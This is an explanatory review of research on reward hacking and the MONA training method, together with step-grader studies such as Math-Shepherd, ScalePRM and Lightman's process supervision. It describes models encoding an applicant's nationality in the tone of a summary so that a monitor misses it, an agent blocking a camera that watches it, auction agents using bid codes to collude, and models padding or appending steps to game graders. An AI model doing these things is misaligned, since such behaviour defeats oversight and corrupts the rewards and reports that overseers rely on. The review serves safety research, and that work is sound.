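The signal was in the tone of the ordinary RL model's summaries. One applicant was a 38-year-old teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the model wrote that she had very little disposable income and that this needed careful consideration. Neither summary mentioned nationality. In other cases, the model made an application look worse by dwelling on missing information, such as credit history. MONA's summaries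 were more neutral and stayed closer to the facts in the application.

Farquhar and colleagues know of no earlier demonstration that a language model can learn to encode hidden information under standard RL. Previous studies had generally suggested the encoding scheme to the model or used unusual training arrangements. The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the encoding, because a run in which the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign gave similar results.

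A negative tone might sway any reader, so the researchers tested whether this was really a multi-step hack by giving the summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and comparing its reward with the trained model's. Early in ordinary RL training, the frozen copy did nearly as well, so the model was exploiting how an untrained reader responds to tone. By the end, the trained model had a large advantage, and the frozen copy did worse with the summaries than it had earlier. The model had learned to write a signal in the first step and read it in the second, and the two skills depended on each other.

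MONA removed the incentive for both versions, but the hack returned when the team based approval on the decisions of a frozen model.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, adapts a toy problem about an agent that interferes with the sensor monitoring it. The agent moves on a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row toward the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to push in one box. But if the agent first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push in both.

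Each box earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the moves subtract at most 0.5 points in total, which is less than the 1 point the second box adds. An agent that maximizes its total will therefore block the camera whenever it has enough moves to earn the second point.

Unlike the two-step language tasks, this environment let the researchers vary the quality of the approval and the optimization horizon. They worked out a policy that always behaves as intended and used the total reward it would earn from each position as the approval. In effect, the overseer forecast perfectly and did not want the second box. For the main runs, they used value iteration, which calculates the best action for every position exactly, without a neural network.

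With a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often, even though the approval was still perfect.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, a myopic agent became less reliable at the task and needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. When the researchers removed the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Very noisy approval can therefore be less safe than no approval, presumably because random errors sometimes reward moves that lead toward the hack.

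Finding a safe horizon is easy in a grid where the designers know the hack. In a variant with four boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative estimate.

The team also trained neural networks on the grid with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, and averaged ten runs for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data that Google DeepMind released:

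| Behavior | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

This contrast is a little harder to interpret than those in the language tasks. The paper says that both methods had the same supervision in all three environments, but its description of the PPO runs does not specify whether ordinary RL also received the approval. If it did not, part of the gap could come from the information about the intended behavior in the approval. The value-iteration runs avoid this problem because they kept the approval and changed only the horizon.

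### Unlearning a hack

MONA could reduce hacking by steering exploration so that the agent rarely tries the hack, or by not reinforcing the hack when the agent does try it. Only the second effect would help with a model that already hacks.

To test whether MONA depends on a well-behaved starting point, the researchers started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior and taught the agent to push in a single box, in about as many steps as learning the task from scratch. They ran this three times and plotted the best run, but report that the other two looked similar. The results suggest that MONA does not need a well-behaved starting point, and support the claim that it changes what training rewards. However, the overseer was again perfect, and nobody has shown the same unlearning in a language model with an overseer that overlooks the hack.

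### Limits of the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues call their environments model organisms, after the simple species that biologists breed to study a disease. They chose a test grader that ignored coverage and a data set in which nationality revealed every answer. Researchers can use such tasks to test whether a remedy works against loophole-seeking, but not to measure how common loophole-seeking is in ordinary training. The tasks are also short. The language tasks have only two steps, so they cannot show how MONA would perform on a project in which a model takes hundreds of actions and an overseer must forecast the value of each one.

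In the programming task, the prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. The researchers added this to leave room for improvement, because Gemini 1.5 Flash had already trained heavily on similar problems. Without the prompt, the model still learned the multi-step hack under ordinary RL and not under MONA, but MONA no longer improved its programming. The evidence that MONA can improve programming therefore depended on the prompt, although the difference in hacking did not. The researchers consider the prompt a significant change that probably affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

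Outsiders cannot repeat the language experiments exactly, because the training procedure includes proprietary details. The team released code only for the grid experiment. The team chose training settings under which both methods worked and did not tune them further, so the direction of the gap between the methods is more informative than its size.

A third language environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it would pay. The winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions, so the pair could do very well by taking turns letting each other win for a penny. The researchers expected agents trained with ordinary RL to learn this collusion, and agents trained with MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to bid up to their limits.

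In the auctions, the ordinary RL agents ended up behaving like the MONA agents, without settling into collusion. Along the way, the agents tried several ways to collude. Some stated their limits in messages, and some hinted that they would not compete hard in a round. Others used the opening bid as a code, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. These attempts raised their rewards, but none became a stable habit. The team attributes this to the learning setup, which involved updates from several agents and much longer episodes. The results are therefore not evidence against MONA, but it still lacks a successful demonstration on longer language tasks. They also suggest that ordinary RL does not find every multi-step hack that would increase reward.

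The MONA paper advises developers not to use the method on the systems of early 2025. The researchers considered those agents too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the likely loss of performance. Developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking, so the paper recommends improving monitoring first. It makes an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised violations of some safety property and do not trust the monitor to catch them all. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the training favors failures that the monitor cannot detect. The advice would stop applying as agents became able to hide their reward hacking or resist patching.

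As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of either language experiment, and no test of MONA on longer tasks with language agents. A survey by Wang and colleagues lists MONA among the responses to deception by agents, which it covers alongside hacks such as calling a search tool and then guessing the answer, but it doesn't test the method. Heath reran the value-iteration experiment on the grid and tried trained models as overseers in short pilot runs, but did not repeat the full PPO training. *Do models say what they learn?* uses a similar loan task with another language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It tests whether a model trained to decide by nationality or age will admit this in its written reasoning, but not whether myopic training would have prevented the model from learning to decide that way.

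## How outcomes get back into the step reward

Myopic optimization stops training from crediting a step with later rewards, but it does not control what the step's own reward measures. An overseer could wait until the task ends and then score an earlier step based on the result. Each step would still get its own reward, but that reward would depend on the outcome, so any loophole in the outcome measure would return. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on observing an action's consequences. Several common methods for scoring the steps of a language model's work break this rule.

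### Six ways to construct approval

The MONA paper describes six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action if it would help. The agent gains only from actions that the overseer could put to use, which makes this one of the safest options and the most restrictive.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent then does. People can often judge a plan that they could not have devised or carried out, so this admits more good strategies. It also admits actions that merely look promising. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they place the approval in their main experiments here.
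3. The overseer delegates the prediction to something more capable, such as a prediction market or a research team. The predictor may then understand a loophole that the overseer does not. In the loan task, traders could notice that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and forecast a high reward without mentioning why.
4. The overseer completes the task from that point, in a realistic simulator or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward obtained. This excludes hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but admits those that the overseer might complete unknowingly. The agent gains by setting up such a hack and nudging the overseer to finish it.
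5. The agent completes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the step by the consequences. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the real environment that the simulator lacks.
6. The agent completes the task in the real environment, and the overseer turns the final reward into approval by the same calculation that RL would use. This is ordinary RL under another name.

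Further down the list, approval depends more on the outcome the agent achieves. This tends to raise the measured reward and reduce safety. But a loophole can also enter the step reward without anyone observing the outcome, for example when traders in a prediction market forecast the measured reward.

### Approval from a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the ways to base approval on outcomes in the loan task, where a model summarizes an application and then decides from the summary alone. They used a *rollout*, which continues the task from a given step to see how it ends. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic. In another set of runs, for comparison, the approval came from a language model that rated the summary directly.

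Using a frozen copy removes the model's incentive to coordinate with its own future self, but not its incentive to coordinate with the frozen copy. Although the frozen copy could not learn a private code, it did respond to the tone of the summaries, and the trained model quickly learned to convey nationality through that tone. Swapping the nationality in the applications again changed the decisions.

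Myopia gave no protection because the rollout turned a two-step hack into a single-step one. Suppose a neutral summary leads the frozen copy to the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and a slanted summary does so 90% of the time. With +1 for a rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, the neutral summary gets an average approval of 0.4 and the slanted one 0.8. Both values are part of the first step's reward, so myopic optimization reinforces the slant directly.

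In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed countering flattery by showing overseers a simulation of what an AI's action would lead to, since a user may rate bad advice highly until its results become visible. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help with single-step hacks like flattery, but argue that for future superhuman models it would be safer to keep basing approval on foresight and deal with them by other means.

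### Approval from a learned classifier

The approval in the camera experiment came from a policy that always behaved as intended, which no developer of a real system would have. Heath replaced that policy with two simple classifiers trained on sampled episodes. Both take the time, the state of the grid and the move as inputs. One estimates the probability of the intended behavior, and the other estimates the probability of the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

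In the best run with this learned approval, Heath observed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million. In other settings, the agents also did not return to heavy hacking but mostly failed at the task.

These runs provide little evidence about safety because, as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most configurations also had only one random seed. Longer training might bring back the capability, the hacking or both. Heath could not tell whether MONA had constrained the agents or the classifiers were too weak for the agents to learn anything from them.

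The design also loses part of MONA's appeal, because a classifier that estimates the probability of a hack must learn from examples somebody has identified as hacks, while MONA is meant to prevent hacks nobody recognizes. Heath left approval based on rollouts to future work, so the loan experiment remains the main evidence on that part of the list.

### Step labels made from final answers

Developers who train models to reason can avoid the expense of human labels by basing step scores on outcomes. A *process reward model*, which learns to score the intermediate steps of a solution, needs many labeled steps, and paying people to label them is expensive for difficult mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with rollouts and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

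To label a step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from that step. A program compares the final answer of each attempt, or rollout, with the known answer. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

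Wang, Li and colleagues used eight rollouts per step on about 440,000 solutions, and trained their process reward model on the hard labels for convenience. They then trained the language model Mistral-7B with the reward model's scores as step rewards, which raised its accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training it on a learned outcome score instead raised its accuracy to 81.8%.

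The labels are attached to steps, but they are computed only from final answers, and nobody checks whether each step is valid. A wrong step gets a good label if the completer recovers from it, and a pointless one does if the completer would have succeeded anyway. Hard labels make this more likely because they mark a step as good if any rollout from it succeeds. If each rollout has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 57% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, adds that a rollout may reach the correct answer by an invalid path. Outcome supervision has the same weakness at the level of whole solutions.

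The problem becomes more serious when the final check has a loophole. In the earlier example, a model writes tests and then a program that must pass them. Suppose its programs pass half the tests on average when the tests are thorough, and all of them when the tests are trivial. Rollout labels would then be 0.5 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones. A myopic learner would write trivial tests, because the label for the first step already includes the reward from the second. Farquhar and colleagues list the Math-Shepherd method among those that their rule excludes.

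A process reward model predicts how rollouts would end without observing the outcome of the step it is scoring, much as an overseer forecasts how useful a step will be. But it has learned from measured results what tends to precede success, including patterns that no person has noticed or would endorse. Like the prediction market, it forecasts the measured reward, and the forecast can include a loophole.

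Later methods have refined these labels but still derive them from final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still describes the hard and soft versions as the two common strategies. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a 2024 variant by Setlur and colleagues, who added a term for progress, measured by how much a step improves a separate reference policy's chance of success. This term avoids rewarding a step merely because the problem was already nearly solved, but success still means reaching the right final answer.

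*PRO-CUA* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer. For each recorded situation, the agent proposes several actions, none of which is carried out. A grading model sees the instruction, the earlier actions, the proposed action and a screenshot, and decides whether the action advances the task. This design was meant to avoid resource-intensive browser sessions, but it also means the grader must judge each action without seeing its result. This keeps outcomes out of the reward as long as the grader was not itself trained on them.

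### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long known that extra step rewards can create new loopholes. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point per round trip, and going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

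The slides present a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper of the same title. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. When an action a takes the agent from s to a new state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1 and potentials that rise by 3 at each position, a forward move earns 3 extra points and a backward move loses 3. Going back and forth again costs 2 points per round trip.

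Over a whole episode with γ = 1, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(start), which no action can change. The same holds with discounting and from any point in the episode onward. The extra rewards therefore lower the value of every action available in state s by Φ(s), which leaves the actions' ranking unchanged.

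Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other kind of added reward can change them in some environments. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not require the potential to be accurate. Even a very poor potential preserves the ranking of policies, though it may slow learning.

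This protects against new loopholes like the circling bicycle, but it preserves every loophole in the original reward. Suppose only the program earns a task reward, which is 0.5 after thorough tests and 1.0 after trivial ones. An overseer who strongly prefers thorough tests assigns a potential of 0.9 to the state after thorough tests and 0.1 to the state after trivial ones. The start and end states have a potential of zero, and γ = 1.

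| Reward | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping for the tests | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| Task reward for the program | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shaping for the program | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overseer's preference vanishes from the total, and ordinary RL still favors trivial tests. No choice of potential could change this.

Myopic optimization prevents the cancellation because it credits the tests only with the first row. With the overseer's potentials, that row is 0.9 and 0.1, so the model learns to write thorough tests. But if the potentials come from rollouts, the row becomes 0.5 and 1.0, and the myopic learner takes the loophole too. Unfortunately, engineers have the most reason to choose that kind of potential because, as Klassen notes, setting Φ(s) to the highest total reward obtainable from s makes learning easy, since the immediate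 rewards then show which action is best at each step.

Recent work on language models uses this idea. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools and scores each tool call by comparing whether the model can answer correctly before and after it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) models its credit for individual steps on a potential based on the chance of completing a proof. Neither paper claims that the guarantee holds exactly, because the potentials are estimates and the training procedures differ from the theorem's assumptions. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when developers update the potential along with the policy. These departures from the theorem may change which behavior training favors, but there is no particular reason to expect the change to remove a loophole.

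### When step rewards preserve the best outcome

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for maximizing the process reward to always preserve outcome-optimal behavior, whatever form the step rewards take. At every point in an episode, all the actions that lead to the highest total process reward, assuming the best possible continuation, must also be among those that lead to the best final outcome.

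The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions, but a companion result shows how much error the condition allows. If the best action beats every worse one by at least g in outcome value, the process reward preserves the choice as long as its estimate of each action's total value is off by less than g/2. In the example above, trivial tests lead by 0.5, so any process reward whose totals differ from the outcome values by less than 0.25 will still favor them.

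Wu and colleagues wanted to preserve the best outcome, and their experiments contained no loophole. A model chose among tools of varying cost and reliability before guessing a hidden answer. The researchers varied how much credit each choice received for later progress, from none to full. With little credit, the trained models resembled a rule that looks one step ahead, and with more they resembled the optimal long-term plan. The switch came when later progress counted at 50% to 70% of its full weight per step. From about 95%, the process reward no longer favored any action that was worse for the outcome on the test cases.

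A designer who suspects a loophole can use the condition to identify step rewards that won't remove it. If a hack is the only action that maximizes the measured outcome at some point, any step reward that satisfies the condition must favor the hack there. To remove the incentive, the step reward has to change which action is best. A proof that process supervision leaves the optimum unchanged is therefore reassuring about capability, but it also shows that the incentive to use the hack remains.

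A method called TASPO carries the outcome over by another route. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, start from the common procedure that compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and that gives every step of an attempt the same credit or blame. Their method adjusts this credit in three stages:

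1. A language model reads the successful attempts and extracts guidance, such as what must happen before a certain action will work. It keeps only the guidance that applies to the attempt under review.
2. The policy calculates how likely it would have been to take each action with and without the guidance.
3. Actions that the guidance makes more likely get a larger share of the credit in a good attempt and a smaller share of the blame in a bad one.

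The weights are always positive and average 1 over the attempt, so they change each step's share of the outcome's credit but never its sign. Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 10.6% over the unmodified procedure across three sets of tasks and three language models.

Letting the outcome take priority over judgments of individual steps is sensible when the final check is reliable, because a mistaken judgment about one step cannot turn success into failure. But if the check has a loophole, the successful attempts may include hacks, and the guidance extracted from them can describe how to hack. The limit on the weights also prevents the overseer from removing the reward for a bad step. If the weights can range from 0.5 to 1.5, a step that sets up a hack in an attempt with a credit of +1 still receives at least +0.5, however little the guidance supports it.

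## How step graders improve reasoning and how they are gamed

Even when step scores don't depend on the final result, the grader that assigns them makes mistakes. How much harm these mistakes do depends largely on how developers use the scores. Language models have solved more mathematics problems when graders picked the best of many finished solutions. But when graders supplied the training reward, some models learned to pad their solutions with needless steps, and others learned to add a second problem that they could already solve.

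### Training a step grader and using its scores

A process reward model is usually a language model trained further on labeled solutions. It takes a problem and a solution up to the end of some step, then outputs the probability that the step is correct. The labels may come from people, other models or rollouts, as in Math-Shepherd. An *outcome reward model* works similarly but is trained only on whether each solution reached the right final answer.

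To rank complete solutions, developers must combine many step scores into one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and if one falls to 0.1, the product drops to 0.08. Multiplying slightly penalizes long solutions. Using the lowest step score instead worked almost as well.

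The simplest use of a grader is to have a model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score. The model does not change, which limits the effect of the grader's errors. Choosing the best of N solutions makes any particular output at most N times as likely. Suppose a model writes a certain worthless solution once in a million attempts, and the grader always gives it a perfect score. Picking the best of 1,860 attempts, the largest number Lightman and colleagues used, returns that solution less than 0.2% of the time.

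Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Training can reinforce a worthless solution only after the model produces one, but each high score then makes similar solutions more likely, until the model may produce little else. Training also moves the model toward kinds of text that were absent from the grader's own training data, where the grader's scores are least reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws in the grader without reasoning any better.

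### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision. The DeepMind researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model and a set of grade-school word problems.

In the most outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate every line of solutions written by people. The team also trained an outcome reward model and a process reward model. For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

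The researchers counted wrong final answers. They also had people check 200 correctly answered problems per model for wrong steps, because a program can filter out wrong answers but not bad reasoning behind right ones.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
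| RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly the same share of wrong answers, but many more of the outcome-trained model's right answers relied on a wrong step. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12, but justified the second multiplication by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

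Uesato and colleagues reduced the share of correct answers with reasoning errors from 14.0%, in the best earlier system, to 3.4%. The 3.4% came from a model that imitated human solutions and then trained on the outcome reward model, so step labels alone were not responsible for it. The versions that used the process reward model did about as well. The lowest figures also can't be ranked because the raters disagreed. The 3.4% becomes 0% if both raters must agree on an error and 6.8% if one is enough.

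The outcome reward model did well because it had effectively learned to grade steps. Its scores matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. They caution that this may be special to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, bad behavior can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether outcome labels are good enough in tasks that contain a loophole.

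The run that trained on the process reward model was close to myopic optimization. At each point the model proposed 96 possible next steps, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. It then learned to imitate the finished solutions. Raters found few wrong steps afterward, so there was little sign of gaming. But the procedure lasted at most five rounds, which put far less optimization pressure on the grader than hundreds of updates would.

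### Step labels on harder mathematics

OpenAI's comparison six months later, by Lightman and colleagues, used competition mathematics and models based on GPT-4. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The labelers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. The team mostly gave them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current grader, because each contained an error the grader had missed. The team also trained an outcome reward model on a much larger set of solutions, 100 per problem, labeled by checking the final answer.

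Each grader then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues report that the process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model scored 63.8%.

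The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the researchers added a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used the large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained small graders on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- a judgment of each step by the large grader
- a single judgment of the whole solution by the large grader
- a check of the final answer

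Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The large grader's single judgment came second, ahead of the final-answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between these two to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The final-answer check marks such solutions as correct, which misleads a grader that learns from outcomes. The study scored the solutions its graders chose by final answer alone, so it did not measure how often wrong reasoning led to a right answer among them. Uesato and colleagues' human checks provide more direct evidence on this.

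On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model's choices became slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the model scored above the right ones. The process reward model showed no such decline, but it also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently colored balls to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The process reward model chose a solution that put the probability of the bags ending up the same at 1/6 instead of 1/3. The solution counted only five ways for this to happen because it didn't account for Bob having two balls of the color he must return.

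Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions against either grader. Their results show that step labels produce a grader that is harder to fool by searching through a fixed model's output, but not how hard it would be to fool if a model were trained on its scores.

### Three ways to game a step grader in training

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a step grader's scores. To avoid needing human labels or known answers, they had a language model check each step of a solution sixteen times and used the majority judgments as labels. Their best grader explains and judges each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The seven-billion-parameter model they trained with this grader wrote sixteen solutions to each problem. The training program subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divided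 the result by the group's standard deviation.

With suitable restrictions, training with a step grader worked better than training on final-answer checks. The model trained with the step grader solved an average of 47.4% of problems across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on answer checks and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Without the restrictions, models found three ways to game the grader.

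The first hack appeared when the reward was only the grader's verdict, 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Models learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that they could solve. The grader judged the appended problem and awarded 1 to a solution that deserved 0. Within 50 to 100 updates, the average training reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. A grader that gave only a final verdict failed in the same way after about 400 updates, so the hack is not specific to step grading. The researchers stopped it by giving 0 reward to any solution with more than one answer or any text after the answer.

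Another version added the share of steps that the grader marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict.

A solution that fails because one of its five steps is wrong earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into nineteen smaller ones, the same failed solution earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this small difference. If all sixteen attempts fail, and half earn 0.32 and half 0.38, the padded solutions score +1 and the others −1. These are the same scores that a group graded on the verdict alone gets when half its attempts succeed and half fail. Padding a failed solution to a problem that is too hard for the model can therefore earn as much credit as solving an easier one. On one problem, the model's solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training, with simple additions split into several calculations.

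Rahman and colleagues also tried giving a step credit or blame only when the grader's judgment of it agreed with the solution's overall result. In a failed solution, only the steps marked wrong received blame. Solutions grew even longer under this rule because the grader caught few errors in long solutions.

A reward rule from earlier work led to the opposite hack, in which models soon put the whole solution into a single step. Under this rule, each step in a K-step solution earns 1/K if correct and −1/K if not. The program subtracts the average reward of all steps in the group, then credits each step with its own result plus those of all later steps. Suppose most attempts have five steps and three-quarters of the steps are correct, so the average step reward is about 0.1. In a flawless five-step solution, each step earns 0.2, or 0.1 above average. Credit falls from 0.5 for the first step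 to 0.1 for the last, with a mean of 0.3. A one-step solution marked correct earns 1, which gives it a credit of 0.9. (The program also rescales these numbers, but their order stays the same.) The grader usually marked the opening part of a single-step solution as correct, so later errors went unpenalized.

Myopic optimization would not have stopped the model from appending problems. The model gets no feedback until its solution is complete, so the whole solution is one step under MONA's definition, and appending a problem is a single-step hack. The other two hacks exploit formulas that combine scores across a solution, which makes the credit for one step depend on how many other steps there are. Crediting each step only with its own score would remove that dependence.

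A grader that checks only correctness would favor trivial steps, because they are hard to get wrong. Lightman and colleagues ran into this problem while collecting labels. In an early phase, solutions continued from any step that the labelers accepted, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. The labelers marked such steps neutral and reserved the positive label for steps that advanced the solution. An overseer who forecasts how useful a step will be, as in MONA, also has a reason to score trivial steps lower.

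### Penalties for empty commands

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) encountered another kind of padding while training agents to repair software and use the command line. They divide each attempt into stages, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a repair. The whole attempt gets +1 or −1 based on tests of the final result, and each stage also gets +1 or −1 based on whether it met its goals. A program checks some of these goals, and a language model judges the others.

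In a failed attempt, each step earns −0.8 if its stage succeeded and −1.2 if its stage failed. In a successful attempt, the rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. The stage results count only when all attempts at a task fail or at least 75% succeed. When all fail, only the stage results make one attempt's rewards differ from another's, so an agent can gain by misleading the judge. For instance, if a stage calls for repeatedly trying to fix and retest a program, the agent can run the same test several times without changing anything.

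The researchers responded with six rules that a program checks at every step. The rules penalize the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing or only print fixed text, and rerunning a command in a stage where the agent has changed nothing. A flagged step earns at most −1.

To test the penalties, the team repeated a short, 30-update training run without them. The agent then issued 66.8% more repeated commands than before training and resolved 49.4% of the issues in a standard software benchmark. With the penalties, it resolved 56.0%, and the researchers saw almost none of the penalized behavior.

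This is again mostly patching, because the rules are a list of known tricks. An agent could comply with them by making a pointless edit between two runs of the same test. The near-absence of flagged behavior does not rule out such substitutes. In the Countdown experiment, too, the monitor showed no hacking after the model had switched to a hack the monitor could not detect. The penalty is also weak where the incentive to cheat is greatest. If every attempt fails, a flagged step in a stage that fooled the judge earns −1, still more than the −1.2 for an honest step in a failed stage.

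The patch has some advantages over the ones Yudkowsky imagined. The rules only subtract reward, so they give the agent no new way to earn it, and the final tests count for more than the judge. The higher benchmark score was also measured by those tests rather than by the judge, so any substitute hacks did not cancel out the benefit within 30 updates. Nobody has shown whether the benefit would last through longer training with a more capable agent.

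A more thorough remedy would replace the judge's opinion with checks a program can run. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step graders bring back the gaming that automatic answer checks had removed, and proposes checking that each operation's inputs and outputs match their declared types. Such a check is hard to fool with persuasive wording, but it can confirm only that an operation produced the right kind of result, not that the operation was a sensible choice.

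### Whether approval or outcomes are easier to game

The record of these graders seems to favor rewarding results, as Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue for in *Position*. They want developers to judge a business plan by whether it produces a business, and medical advice by whether it produces health, instead of by how satisfied people are. They argue that an outcome, unlike a rater, "cannot be flattered". A system can still exploit the gap between an outcome and its measurement, but they consider this gap narrower than the one between approval and quality. They would narrow it further by fixing the measure in advance and scoring forecasts with rules that reward honest probabilities most on average.

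Farquhar and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion in the MONA paper. They accept that a model can game an overseer's approval within a single step, but they expect such hacks to be easier to detect and less harmful than multi-step hacks.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Kazeev and Phan use "approval" differently, to mean that a user likes an answer. Their main evidence is that models trained on human ratings learn to agree with people who are wrong. They consider process supervision a complement to outcome measures, and formal proof checking its purest case. They also concede that a system rewarded only for outcomes would learn to deceive users for their own good, for example by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a constraint that no outcome can outweigh.

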